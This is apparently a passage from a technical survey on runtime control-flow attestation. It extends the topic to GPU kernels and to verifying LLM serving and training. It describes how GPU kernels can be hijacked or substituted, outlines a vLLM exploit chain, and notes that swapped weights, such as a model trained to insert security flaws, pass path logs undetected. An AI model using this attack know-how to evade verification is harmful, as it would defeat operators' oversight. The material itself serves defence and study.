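With a 2-kilobyte log, CARAMEL increased the share of processor time available to the program by 7.4 to 65 per cent relative to ACFA. With a 4-kilobyte log, the increase was 35.6 to 150 per cent, but ACFA was not tested at that size, so part of the second improvement may come from the larger log. CARAMEL adds 541 lookup tables (4.5 per cent) and 283 registers (17.2 per cent) to the microcontroller. Most of the hardware it adds beyond ACFA is for the separate serial connection.

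CARAMEL claims that it doesn't give up security, which is true of log delivery. However, the strict version of ACFA keeps a program paused until the verifier has approved its latest log. Under CARAMEL, a hijacked pump can keep running while the log is being sent and checked, until the verifier's reply arrives or the second half of the log fills up. Doubling the log memory reduces waiting, but it also lets the pump run longer before the verifier receives evidence of the first illegal jump.

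## Attesting code that runs on a GPU

All the schemes described so far record the path that code takes on a CPU. A program that runs a neural network usually does most of its computing on a GPU, a second processor with its own instructions, so a record of the CPU's path leaves out that computing.

### Launching a kernel

The part of the program that runs on the CPU is called the host program. Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, describe how it uses an NVIDIA GPU:

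1. It reserves GPU memory and copies the input there.
2. It launches a GPU kernel, which is a program that runs on the GPU and has nothing to do with an operating system kernel. It specifies how many blocks of threads to start and how many threads each block contains.
3. The driver, which has loaded the kernel's machine code into GPU memory, sends the GPU a launch command.
4. The GPU distributes the blocks among its streaming multiprocessors, of which it has tens or hundreds.

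All the threads run the same code on different data. The hardware groups them into warps of 32 threads that execute each instruction together. If a branch sends some threads one way and some the other, the warp diverges. The GPU then runs one group while the other waits, and switches between them until they rejoin. A 32-bit active mask shows which threads are running.

Suppose a robot uses this kernel to look for obstacles, with one thread for each point in a depth image:

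```
A   read the distance; if it is under 1 metre, go to B; otherwise go to C
B   mark an obstacle; go to D
C   mark the point as clear; go to D
D   store the result; end
```

If 10 of a warp's 32 points are close, the GPU runs A for all 32 threads, B for 10, C for 22 and D for all 32.

A CPU trace shows only that the host program called the function that launches the GPU kernel. The CPU treats the kernel's machine code as data, so no jump in the host program leads into it. An attacker can alter that code, or launch a different kernel, without changing the path the CPU takes through the host program. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, doesn't check that the kernel is the intended one.

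### Hijacking a kernel

CUDA programs are written in an extension of C and C++, so they can contain the same memory bugs as CPU programs. Studies of older GPUs concluded that attackers could hardly use these bugs to redirect execution, because the GPU stored return addresses in an undisclosed place and kept code separate from data. Guo and colleagues found that neither is true of newer NVIDIA GPUs, from the V100 to the RTX 4090. These GPUs keep return addresses on the stack, where an overflow can overwrite them.

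GPU memory also has no permission bit that stops the processor from executing data, and programs can write to code pages, so the W⊕X rule that most CPU schemes rely on doesn't hold. Guo and colleagues could reduce the accuracy of neural networks to that of random guessing in the worst cases by attacking them this way. They also found that the GPU's page tables already contain a working read-only bit, which the driver could use to protect code pages. Preventing the execution of data would require a new bit.

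*CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert, 2025) followed this up with return-oriented attacks on GPU code and concluded that GPUs urgently need their own defences. *GHost in the Shell* (Roh, Choi and colleagues) showed that a bug in a GPU kernel can also compromise the host program when the CPU and GPU share an address space.

It is less clear how many real kernels an attacker could hijack. *WarpGuard* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 77 compiled CUDA files and found 1,343 returns, but no naturally exploitable one in third-party code. GPU compilers often copy small functions into their callers, which removes the return, or keep the return address in a register that an overflow can't reach. Santos-Grueiro warns that the search doesn't rule out exploitable returns.

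### SAGE: checking the kernel before it runs

Existing GPU attestation covers code at load time. In NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, for example, the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, describe a way to check a kernel on GPUs without such hardware:

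1. An SGX enclave on the host machine loads a verification function onto the GPU and sends it random challenges.
2. The function computes a checksum over its own code. It occupies every multiprocessor and all the available registers, so malware can't run beside it without slowing it down.
3. The enclave checks the answer and how long it took. Malware would need extra instructions to fake the checksum, so its answer would arrive late.
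4. The function and the enclave agree on a secret key. The function then hashes the user's kernel, and the enclave compares the hash with the expected one.
5. The function calls the kernel directly, so that no other kernel can take its place.

On an NVIDIA A100, the checksum averaged 0.4941 seconds, and Ivanov and colleagues set the limit at 0.4964 seconds. With one extra instruction that did nothing, the shortest time was 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit.

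This test left out the self-modifying code that SAGE needs to detect an altered copy of the function running elsewhere in memory. With that code added, the GPU used only 75 per cent of its computing capacity, down from 99, because it kept waiting for new instructions. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that the unused capacity makes inserted instructions harder to detect, and suggest GPU makers could solve the problem.

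SAGE trusts the GPU driver and the CUDA runtime. After the check, the kernel runs at full speed, and SAGE does not record its execution path. If the robot's kernel has an overflow bug, a malicious input can redirect it after the enclave has approved its hash, just as the overlong message redirected the syringe pump.

### WarpGuard's five attack classes

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, July 2026) presented the first scheme to attest the control flow of a CPU and a GPU together. Most of the researchers work at NVIDIA. Santos-Grueiro's system, also called WarpGuard, is a separate project. From here on, the name refers to the attestation scheme.

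Their example is a robot whose host program selects a neural network, runs it on the GPU and steers by the result. The verifier can be a remote server or a protected safety monitor on the robot, which could stop the motors. They distinguish five classes of attack:

| Class | What the attacker changes | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The host program's path on the CPU | The CPU trace |
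| B | The kernel's path on the GPU | The GPU trace |
| C | The kernel's code, before it reaches the GPU | The kernel's hash |
| D | Which of the program's approved kernels runs | The kernel's hash and the place that launched it |
| E | The number of blocks or threads | The launch settings |

Class E attacks work because kernels use these numbers to divide their data. If the attacker launches the obstacle kernel with half the usual threads, it may process only half the image, even though every thread follows a legitimate path.

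### One record per warp

Recording every thread's path would produce far too much data. WarpGuard instead inserts a hook at the start of each basic block, and only the lowest-numbered active thread in a warp writes a record. The others would write the same thing, since they are executing the same instruction. Each record takes up 16 bytes:

| Field | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Function index | 32 bits | Identifies the function |
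| Block offset | 32 bits | Gives the block's position in the function |
| Multiprocessor number | 16 bits | Identifies the multiprocessor |
| Warp number | 16 bits | Identifies the warp on that multiprocessor |
| Active mask | 32 bits | Shows which threads ran the block |

WarpGuard writes four records, or 64 bytes, for the diverging warp above, while recording each thread separately would take 96. When a warp diverges, each group of threads writes its own records, so the trace still covers every thread.

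WarpGuard also creates a launch record each time the host program starts a kernel. It contains:

- a counter that increases with each launch;
- a hash of the instructions in the kernel and all the functions it can reach;
- the number of blocks and the number of threads per block;
- the call site, meaning the CPU thread and the address of the instruction that made the launch.

A hook inserted in the CPU code saves the call site just before the launch. The prover intercepts the launch, reads the saved call site and sends the complete record to the verifier. It labels the GPU records with the same counter to tie them to the launch that produced them.

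### Three checks on one graph

The verifier uses a composite graph with three parts:

`CFG_comp = (CFG_cpu, G, P)`

CFG_cpu is the host program's control-flow graph. *G* contains a control-flow graph for each kernel, and *P* contains a policy for each call site that lists the permitted kernel hashes and launch settings. The verifier then makes three checks:

1. **CPU trace.** Each CPU thread must follow edges in the host program's graph.
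2. **Launch record.** The call site must have a policy that permits this kernel and these settings. An unknown hash indicates a class C attack, a known hash at the wrong call site indicates class D, and the wrong settings indicate class E.
3. **GPU trace.** The verifier uses the hash to find the kernel's graph. Each warp must follow edges in that graph, with exceptions where threads split up or rejoin.

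Suppose the robot has an obstacle detector with hash 71 and a sign reader with hash 94, and launches each from its own call site. An attacker overwrites a pointer so that call site 5, which should launch the detector, launches the sign reader instead. The robot then receives no warning of a wall ahead.

| Evidence | Honest launch | Substituted launch | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU trace | Reaches call site 5 | Reaches call site 5 | Both paths are valid |
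| Launch record | Counter 12, hash 71, 40 blocks of 256 threads, call site 5 | Counter 12, hash 94, 40 blocks of 256 threads, call site 5 | Site 5 permits only hash 71 |
| GPU trace | A valid path through the detector | A valid path through the sign reader | Each path fits its own kernel's graph |

Checking the CPU and GPU separately would miss this attack, because both traces are valid. The verifier can detect it because the launch record connects the two traces. But if the host program launched both kernels from site 5, the policy would have to permit both hashes, and the verifier couldn't tell which kernel the robot needed at that moment. The verifier also can't distinguish two neural networks that use the same kernels, because the hash covers instructions but not weights.

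The GPU check also has gaps. The verifier accepts a function's return to any of its callers, so it would miss some invalid returns that a shadow stack would catch. It also accepts any destination for an indirect jump, although it reports that the jump occurred. Lindenmeier and colleagues found no such jumps in their test programs, but Santos-Grueiro found 160 indirect jumps and calls in the 77 CUDA files.

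Divergence may also hide an overflow attack that redirects only one thread in a warp. That thread splits off from the others into a new group, and the verifier might accept the illegal jump because it doesn't require an edge to a new group's first block. Lindenmeier and colleagues don't report testing this case.

### Tests on a Jetson Orin Nano

WarpGuard's prototype runs on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. It uses the existing tools DynamoRIO and NVBit to insert hooks into CPU and GPU programs while they run, so it doesn't need source code and can trace closed libraries such as TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running neural networks.

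To test WarpGuard's security, Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced an attack by Guo and colleagues in which an overflow makes one function return into another that should never run. The verifier detected the illegal edge, but the researchers had added an unused call to the second function so that WarpGuard would instrument it. An attacker who jumped to code outside the instrumented functions might leave no records there. The researchers argued from the design that WarpGuard would detect attacks in classes C, D and E, but did not run any.

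The slowdown measurements used SPECaccel 2023, a suite of GPU programs for servers, with its small test inputs. Block-level tracing records every basic block on the GPU, while function-level tracing records only the first block of each function.

| Program | Normal running time | Time spent inserting GPU hooks | Slowdown, block level | Slowdown, function level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spF | 0.56 s | 63.7 s | 128 times | 75 times |
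| swim | 0.25 s | 19.5 s | 113 times | 70 times |
| md | – | – | 9.3 times | 1.3 times |
| ilbdc | 17.8 s | 0.7 s | 2.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Average of the suite | – | – | 39.3 times | 26.7 times |

WarpGuard looks slower in short runs than it would be in a long-running service, because NVBit processes each kernel only once and that processing takes up a larger share of a short run. The average excludes three programs that needed more memory than the device had.

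Block-level tracing slowed eight neural networks in TensorRT by 15.5 to 120 times, and function-level tracing slowed them by 1.9 to 6.9 times. ResNet-50, which classifies images, processed 20.5 queries per second with block-level tracing and 82.1 with function-level tracing. YOLOv3-Tiny, which detects objects, processed 0.22 queries per second with block-level tracing. At one query every four and a half seconds, a moving robot couldn't rely on it to avoid obstacles.

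Lindenmeier and colleagues call the overheads moderate, which is reasonable for function-level tracing of these networks but not for block-level tracing in general. Function-level tracing is faster but provides weaker evidence, since it would miss a hijack that stays within one function.

### Why the instrumentation tools dominate the cost

To find the source of the slowdown, the researchers replaced WarpGuard's hooks with empty ones that recorded nothing, and the programs still ran almost as slowly. In small test programs, DynamoRIO and the empty NVBit hooks each caused a slowdown of up to about five times on their own.

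NVBit adds time by disassembling and rewriting each kernel before its first launch, which accounts for most of the time in spF. It also adds time whenever a warp enters a block, because the warp has to leave the kernel's code to run the hook. The hook matters less when each block does more computing.

Santos-Grueiro's results support this explanation. The system also uses NVBit, which made longer programs take about nine to ten times as long as normal, while each part of the system's security logic added less than 1.3 per cent. On two short test kernels, patching the checks into the machine code in advance avoided the overhead of NVBit's hooks. Each patch needs a reviewed plan for a particular piece of code on one GPU generation, so patching isn't yet a general replacement for NVBit.

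Reducing the hooks' overhead wouldn't reduce the volume of data. At block level, the md program produced 2.52 billion records, or about 40 gigabytes. YOLOv3-Tiny and an image-enhancement network produced 1.2 million and 3.2 million records per launch, compared with at most 42,000 for the other networks. The CPU could neither forward nor check the records from these two networks fast enough.

### What the prototype leaves out

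Several parts of the design are missing or depend on strong assumptions:

- **CPU checking.** The prototype collects CPU traces but doesn't verify them. Lindenmeier and colleagues leave this to existing schemes.
- **Launch policies.** The verifier prints a list of launches, and a person has to compare it with the expected ones. The automatic detection of the sign reader above is therefore part of the design but not of the prototype.
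- **Generated kernels.** Frameworks such as PyTorch can generate GPU kernels at run time, so the verifier has no graph for them in advance.
- **Trusted software.** The operating system, the GPU driver, the CUDA runtime and the prover must all be honest.
- **The trace buffer.** A hijacked kernel can write to the memory that holds its own trace, so it could erase the evidence before the CPU reads it. Sending smaller batches more often shortens this window but doesn't close it.
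- **Injected code.** WarpGuard doesn't cover new instructions that an attacker places in GPU memory, although the GPU would execute them.

The kernel hash is also weaker than the design requires. The prototype uses FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash that doesn't resist deliberate collisions, and applies it to each instruction's position and opcode (the type of operation). According to the security analysis, the hash covers every byte of the instructions. But if the opcode leaves out constants, an attacker could change the obstacle kernel's limit from 1 metre to 1 centimetre without changing the hash.

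### Hardware for tracing GPUs

Lindenmeier and colleagues ask GPU makers for W⊕X protection, which would block injected code, and for one of two recording features. The first is a hash engine on the GPU that condenses the trace and sends only the result. They rejected hashing in software because it took too much of the multiprocessors' time. The second is a circuit that writes the visited addresses directly to protected CPU memory that a hijacked kernel cannot reach. For the CPU, they suggest existing tracing features such as Intel Processor Trace.

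A hash engine would have the same problems as C-FLAT's path digests. It would also need a separate hash for each warp, or normal changes in scheduling would alter the result. Writing out the addresses avoids these problems but requires enough bandwidth for billions of records.

NVIDIA has no public feature of this kind, but AMD does. AMD's *Using thread trace* describes a hardware profiler that captures the exact path of a thread or wave (AMD's equivalent of a warp), and its decoder distinguishes branches taken from branches not taken. The profiler normally traces only one compute unit, the counterpart of a multiprocessor, in each section of the GPU, so a hijacked wave could run on another unit without being recorded. It can also lose data when the buffer fills up. The profiler shows that a GPU can record paths in hardware, but attestation would need complete coverage and a protected buffer.

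### Cheaper checks without a full path

No later scheme for GPU control-flow attestation appears to have been published by December 2026, but a related system by Santos-Grueiro blocks bad jumps on the GPU itself. It checks each thread's return address against an authenticated copy and compares indirect jumps with a list of permitted destinations. In tests, it stopped a hijack that affected only some of a warp's threads. The system appeared a month before Lindenmeier and colleagues wrote that they knew of no control-flow integrity for GPUs.

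*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares a kernel's performance counters with those from healthy runs. It marks the start and end of each kernel so that the verifier can check each one separately, which reduces errors from changes in scheduling. The software version detected four kinds of attack, with detection rates of up to 100 per cent and false-alarm rates as low as zero under controlled conditions. A proposed hardware version adds an average of 4.6 per cent to the running time. Like LightFAt on CPUs, ShadowScope gives a statistical judgement and can't show which path the kernel took.

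Stopping the memory error may be the most practical option for now. *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catches memory corruption on NVIDIA GPUs with an average slowdown of 13 per cent across 44 programs, including two Llama language models. An operator could use a load-time hash to show that a kernel contains such checks, but the hash wouldn't reveal a substituted kernel or a changed number of threads. A launch record could reveal both, and it needs only one entry per launch instead of one for every block a warp enters.

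## Could runtime attestation cover machine learning serving and training?

A robot's obstacle detector launches a few kernels from known places in one program. A server that answers questions with a large language model runs far more software, and some of it doesn't exist until the server starts. In *TaxBreak*, Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) describe the layers that a request passes through:

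1. A serving engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, groups requests into batches. It also manages the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) so that the model needn't recompute them.
2. A framework, usually PyTorch, breaks the model into operations, partly in Python.
3. For some operations, a native library such as cuBLAS selects a suitable GPU kernel.
4. The CUDA runtime and driver submit the kernel to the GPU.

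The model generates one token at a time for each request, so the server repeats most of this work for every token.

Several optimisations make the list of kernels hard to predict. According to its developers, vLLM compiles models by default, tuning the kernels' settings and choosing between libraries for matrix multiplication. It also captures sequences of launches as CUDA graphs, which the CPU can replay with a single command. A controller picks the graph for each batch, according to vLLM's *CUDA Graphs*. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) describes how SGLang can split a graph into segments and run other operations between them.

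Other systems merge kernels. *FlashMoE* (2025) uses one kernel for a computation that takes up to 550 kernel launches in other systems, and *MonoMoE* (2026) mentions an engine that runs an entire language model in a single long-lived kernel. A launch record could therefore represent one addition or a whole model.

Training adds collective communication, in which GPUs combine their results. Suppose four GPUs each calculate that a weight should change by 2, and then average their results. If an attacker makes one GPU send −6 instead, the average is 0 and the weight doesn't change. The other three GPUs store the wrong result even though they ran the right code along the right path.

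### What production attestation covers

NVIDIA's confidential computing checks the GPU before any of this begins. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the driver first sets up an encrypted session with the GPU's firmware, and that CUDA programs can run only after attestation succeeds. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier can learn:

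- the GPU's model and identity, and whether its certificates are valid;
- the firmware and driver versions, and whether the GPU's measurements match the reference values;
- whether secure boot is on and debugging is off;
- whether the report contains the verifier's nonce.

Nothing on the list describes the user's kernels, launches, weights or data. The "driver" measurements also cover less than their name suggests. In a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reports that attestation still passed after they modified the driver's kernel module. The reply explains that the GPU signs measurements of its own firmware, including the firmware that the driver loads, but doesn't check the driver on the CPU. The confidential virtual machine's own measurements have to cover that driver.

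Operators therefore combine evidence from the CPU and the GPU. In Intel's arrangement, Intel's service is one verifier, and a separate NVIDIA service compares the GPU's evidence with reference values. A model owner can withhold the key to encrypted weights until such checks pass. The policy in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires acceptable measurements from both the CPU platform and the GPU. This is a launch check, like the one the syringe pump passed.

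Scale is a further problem. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe confidential virtual machines with up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the same protection for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, but attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system was still listed as a challenge in a talk at the CC Summit (2026). NVIDIA is helping to build a site in Japan with 27,500 GPUs, equivalent to about 380 such racks.

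Confidential mode also rules out one of the lower-overhead kinds of runtime evidence. NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in this mode because they could leak information about the computation. A scheme like ShadowScope, which needs those counters, would have to run in a less protected development mode.

### How much evidence each level would produce

The amount of evidence depends mostly on how often the server launches kernels. Vellaisamy and colleagues counted 8,437 launches while Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, generated ten tokens without CUDA graphs. This took 188 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H100, which comes to about 45,000 launches per second.

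A model that needs more launches per token doesn't necessarily make more per second. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. It made about 11 times as many launches per step as Llama, but each step also took about 11 times as long. A single CPU thread issues the launches one after another, which limits the rate.

A launch record like WarpGuard's, but with a secure 32-byte hash, could fit in 64 bytes. Recording every launch would then produce 2.9 megabytes per second for each GPU.

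CUDA graphs greatly reduce the number of records. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) measured a model with about 7 billion parameters on an H100. Replaying each step's launches as one graph cut the time per token from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds. At that speed, logging one record per replay produces 85 records, or 5.4 kilobytes, per second. The verifier must also know which kernels the graph contains, so the prover would have to hash the graph at capture.

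Recording basic blocks produces much more data. In tests by Lindenmeier and colleagues, the largest neural-network trace was 51 megabytes per launch, but most networks produced only 1,700 to 42,000 records per launch, at 16 bytes each. If a language model's kernels produced a similar number of records, 45,000 launches per second would generate between 1.2 and 30 gigabytes of evidence per second.

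The table extends these rates to all 27,500 GPUs at the Japanese site. The last row assumes a training step every ten seconds and a 256-byte record from each GPU, which is enough to hold several hashes.

| What the prover records | One GPU | 27,500 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Every basic block | 1.2–30 GB/s | 34–830 TB/s |
| Every kernel launch | 2.9 MB/s | 79 GB/s |
| Every graph replay | 5.4 KB/s | 150 MB/s |
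| Every training step | 26 bytes/s | 0.7 MB/s |

These estimates are rough because the block counts come from image networks on a small robot computer and the launch rates come from serving. Training kernels usually process more data and run longer, so a training job would probably launch fewer per second.

An H100 can move 3,350 gigabytes per second to and from its memory, so even 30 gigabytes per second would use less than 1 per cent of its memory bandwidth. Checking the records is harder, because the low estimate is 76 million records per second and ReCFA's verifier processed about 1 million CPU events per second. At that rate, each GPU would need dozens of verifiers.

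Launch records are much more manageable, especially because a serving engine repeats nearly the same sequence for every token. A grammar like BLAST's could compress hours of these records into a short set of rules. But records that compress this well contain little information about what the model computed.

### The same path with different weights

Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices. This simplified kernel calculates one number from a row of weights `w` and a list of inputs `x`:

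```
total = 0
for k = 0 to n - 1:
    total = total + w[k] * x[k]
store total
```

The loop runs *n* times whatever the numbers are. With weights (2, 3) and inputs (4, 5), the result is 23. If an attacker changes the weights to (3, −1), the result is 7, but the kernel executes the same instructions in the same order. Changing the inputs doesn't affect the path either. This is the same kind of attack as the one on the pump's `reply` pointer, except that here nearly all the important data can change without changing the path log.

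A log that distinguishes *N* possible paths can carry at most log₂*N* bits of information, however well the recorder works. If a kernel has only one path for a given matrix size, *N* is 1 and the log carries zero bits about the weights.

Measurements of models support this. Llama-3.2-1B took 850 kernel launches to process a 512-token prompt and about 844 to generate each new token, although processing the prompt involves far more arithmetic. CUDA graphs rely on the same regularity. An engine can replay a captured sequence of launches for many prompts because the words in a prompt don't normally change which kernels the model runs.

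A launch log would still reveal some substitutions. A model with fewer layers launches fewer kernels, and a lower-precision version often needs different ones, so the log might expose a provider that secretly serves a cheaper model. It would not reveal a switch to different weights with the same dimensions, such as those of a version trained to insert security flaws into code. In training, it would miss altered examples or labels as long as the batches kept their usual shape.

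### Where the path does vary

**Routing to experts.** In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router chooses the experts for each token. A router that picks 8 experts out of 64 has about 4.4 billion possible choices, so each choice can carry up to 32 bits of information. Changed weights or prompts will often lead to different choices. But the verifier can't tell which choices are right without rerunning the model up to that layer, and at that point it could compare the results directly. Many kernels also represent the choice as a list of numbers instead of a branch. *MonoMoE* selects the experts inside its single kernel, so a record of kernel launches can't show which ones were chosen.

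The model produces a probability for each possible next token, and the engine samples one. The control-flow path usually shows only whether generation continued or stopped. To check which token was chosen, the verifier needs the probabilities and the random number the engine used.

The engine's scheduler runs on the CPU and decides which requests to group, which to delay and which cached results to reuse. It is ordinary branching code, so a path log would record many of these decisions. However, the log would also need to identify the requests and cache blocks to show whether one user's data had reached another.

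A model's output may include a tool call, which is a request for the host program to do something such as search the web or run a command. A path log could provide useful evidence that the program skipped a permission check, but it wouldn't show which command the program ran. A short record of the tool, its arguments and the permission decision would be easier to check.

### Evidence about the computation itself

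Four other kinds of evidence deal more directly with weights, data and results.

A prover can hash the weights as it loads them and include the hash in its signed report. For training, it can extend a register at every step, as a TPM does for loaded programs:

register ← H(register ‖ weights ‖ batch ‖ settings)

Each item here stands for its hash. The records are tiny, but hashing large models takes time. Chen's test model has 15.2 gigabytes of weights, so hashing it at 2 gigabytes per second would take about eight seconds. That is acceptable once at start-up but not at every training step, so a trainer might hash only periodic checkpoints or spread the work over many GPUs. As with any static attestation, the report stays the same if an attacker later changes the weights in GPU memory.

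Recomputation can detect such a change. A verifier with its own copy of the model reruns some requests and compares the outputs. If it checks a random 1 per cent of requests and the provider has altered 300 replies, the probability of checking at least one altered reply is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If the provider has altered only one reply, the probability is 1 per cent. The provider must commit to its outputs before it learns which ones the verifier will check.

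An honest rerun can also produce different text, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find the first token that differs and check how likely the original token was in the rerun, a rule that a verifier could adopt. Rounding could explain the difference if the rerun gives its own token a probability of 49 per cent and the original 48 per cent, but if the probabilities are 90 and 1 per cent, something else probably changed.

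*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) makes these comparisons more precise. The provider sends a compact fingerprint of the model's largest internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier reprocesses the whole reply at once, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and compares the resulting values with the fingerprint. In the researchers' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. The verifier still needs the weights and a suitable GPU, so this doesn't help a customer whose provider keeps the model secret, unless both trust a third party to do the checking.

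Cryptographic proofs remove that requirement. They rely on the fact that checking a matrix multiplication can be much easier than performing it. Suppose a prover claims that *WX* = *C*, where

```
W = 1 2     X = 5 6     C = 19 22
    3 4         7 8         43 50
```

The verifier picks a random list of numbers, say *r* = (1, 2), and calculates *Xr* = (17, 23) and then *W*(*Xr*) = (63, 143). It compares this with *Cr*, which is also (63, 143). If the prover had changed the 50 in *C* to 51, *Cr* would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, the check takes on the order of *n*² operations, compared with *n*³ for ordinary matrix multiplication. Proof systems combine related checks with commitments that hide the weights.

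Producing a proof is still slow. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved an inference by a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. An ordinary pass through a model of that size takes less than a second on a data-centre GPU. Training is even harder to prove. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reported about 15 minutes per training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters and batches of 16 images. Chen's test model is roughly 700 times as large as that classifier. Newer systems are probably faster, but they would have to be thousands of times faster to prove every step of a large training run.

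An attested runtime that logs operations, like INTCC, has far less overhead. Bing and colleagues exclude low-level control-flow integrity from their goals because they consider it intractable when engineers change the work as they go. They also note that OAT's approach assumes fixed operations whose legal paths are known in advance.

| Evidence | Reported cost | What the verifier relies on | What it can miss |
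|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of weights and data | One pass over the files | The software that loads and uses them | Changes made after hashing |
| Recomputation | The share of work it repeats | Its own copy of the model and its own hardware | Changes in outputs it doesn't check |
| Proof of inference | Up to 15 minutes for 13 billion parameters | Cryptography and a trusted commitment to the weights | Weights that were harmful from the start |
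| Proof of training | About 15 minutes per step for 10 million parameters | Cryptography and commitments to the data | Harmful examples in the approved data |
| Attested runtime | Under 5 per cent for fine-tuning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | The TEE, the guest system and the runtime | A hijacked runtime |

Recomputation seems the most practical of these for detecting swapped weights or changed prompts, provided someone the customer trusts can hold the model. It gives the verifier the information a path log lacks, and the verifier can choose how much computation to use for it.

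### How attackers get into serving software

Hijacking still matters, because an attacker who controls the serving process could steal the weights or read users' prompts without changing any outputs. Recomputing the outputs would not reveal the attack.

One documented flaw in vLLM closely resembles the attack on the syringe pump. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* describe how an attacker could combine two bugs:

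1. The attacker sends an invalid image. The server's error message reveals a memory address, which reduces the number of guesses needed to find the program's randomised memory layout from 4 billion to about eight.
2. The attacker sends a link to a malicious video. A bug in the JPEG 2000 decoder writes past the end of a memory area, which lets the attacker hijack execution and run commands on the server.

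A default installation required no password. The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.8.3 until the developers fixed it in 0.14.1.

A full path log might have exposed this attack, but only if it covered the native video libraries. That would be difficult because the decoder belongs to OpenCV and FFmpeg, and ReCFA could instrument only part of ffmpeg. The attacker could also have copied the weights before a remote verifier finished checking the log.

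Many other flaws don't involve hijacked jumps. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories for packages related to language models. Code injection was the most common weakness, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation with 22 each. In unsafe deserialisation, a program reconstructs an object from untrusted data and may run code hidden in that data. If the code is Python, a CFG check on the interpreter would pass.

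Zhao and colleagues found flaws that required no injected code. Their tool, GRIEF, sends vLLM and SGLang many valid requests with varying timing and overlap. It found 15 potential vulnerabilities, and the developers have confirmed ten. Seven of the confirmed bugs corrupted shared state or broke the isolation between requests. In one case, a user's answer contained a value from someone else's request because the engine had reused the wrong part of the KV cache. In another, one user's requests made other users wait 1,361 times as long for a first token, then stalled them completely. These runs would pass a check against a CFG extracted from the buggy engine, because the bugs are part of the program.

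So hijacking is one of several real threats to serving software. The advisories don't show how often attackers exploit each kind of flaw, and a single bug in a widely used decoder may matter more than many minor injection bugs.

### Narrow uses and cheaper defences

**Launch policies** are the most promising use of runtime attestation on the GPU. The list of permitted kernels could be short. In Vellaisamy and colleagues' tests, the dense models used 76 or 77 distinct kernel names and the mixture-of-experts models used 222 or 223, although one name can cover several compiled versions. An operator could compile and tune the model on a trusted machine, add the resulting kernels and graphs to the server's measured image, and turn off compilation at run time. The verifier would then accept only the hashes of those kernels and graphs.

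The recorder would have to run outside the serving process, perhaps in the GPU's firmware, because otherwise a hijacked process could forge the records. Even then, a kernel-launch policy wouldn't expose an attacker who copies the weights out of memory, since that needs no new kernel. Merging a whole model into one kernel would simplify the policy but leave fewer launches to check.

**Host control processes**, which start training jobs, select checkpoints or approve tool calls, are a weaker candidate. They make important decisions and handle few events compared with a GPU. If such a process is a small compiled program, a verifier could realistically follow its execution path. But much of this code is Python, so a log of its decisions would be more useful than a log of the interpreter's jumps.

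**Key-release code** is closest to the programs that control-flow attestation handles well. It runs briefly, its expected behaviour is simple, and a mistake could expose a valuable model. HPCCFA suits this task because it blocks unchecked output, but Pott and colleagues found that the method works well only on short or simple sequences. A designer would therefore do better to separate the decision to release a key from the cryptography and attest only the decision. The protection still ends once the server has the key, because a hijacked serving engine can read the decrypted weights.

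For most serving software, preventing a hijack is a better use of effort than detecting one through attestation. An operator could run image and video decoders in a separate process with no access to the weights or the network, or rewrite them in a memory-safe language. In the vLLM attack, that isolation would have left the attacker controlling a decoder with little to steal. CFI would make the remaining native code harder to hijack with little overhead. Safe file formats and strict limits on what the Python process may do would address the injection and deserialisation flaws, which neither CFI nor a path log is designed to catch.

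The virtual machine measurements that production systems already provide can also show that these defences (the isolated decoder, the compiler's protections and the fixed list of kernels) were in place at launch. This adds no work to token generation.
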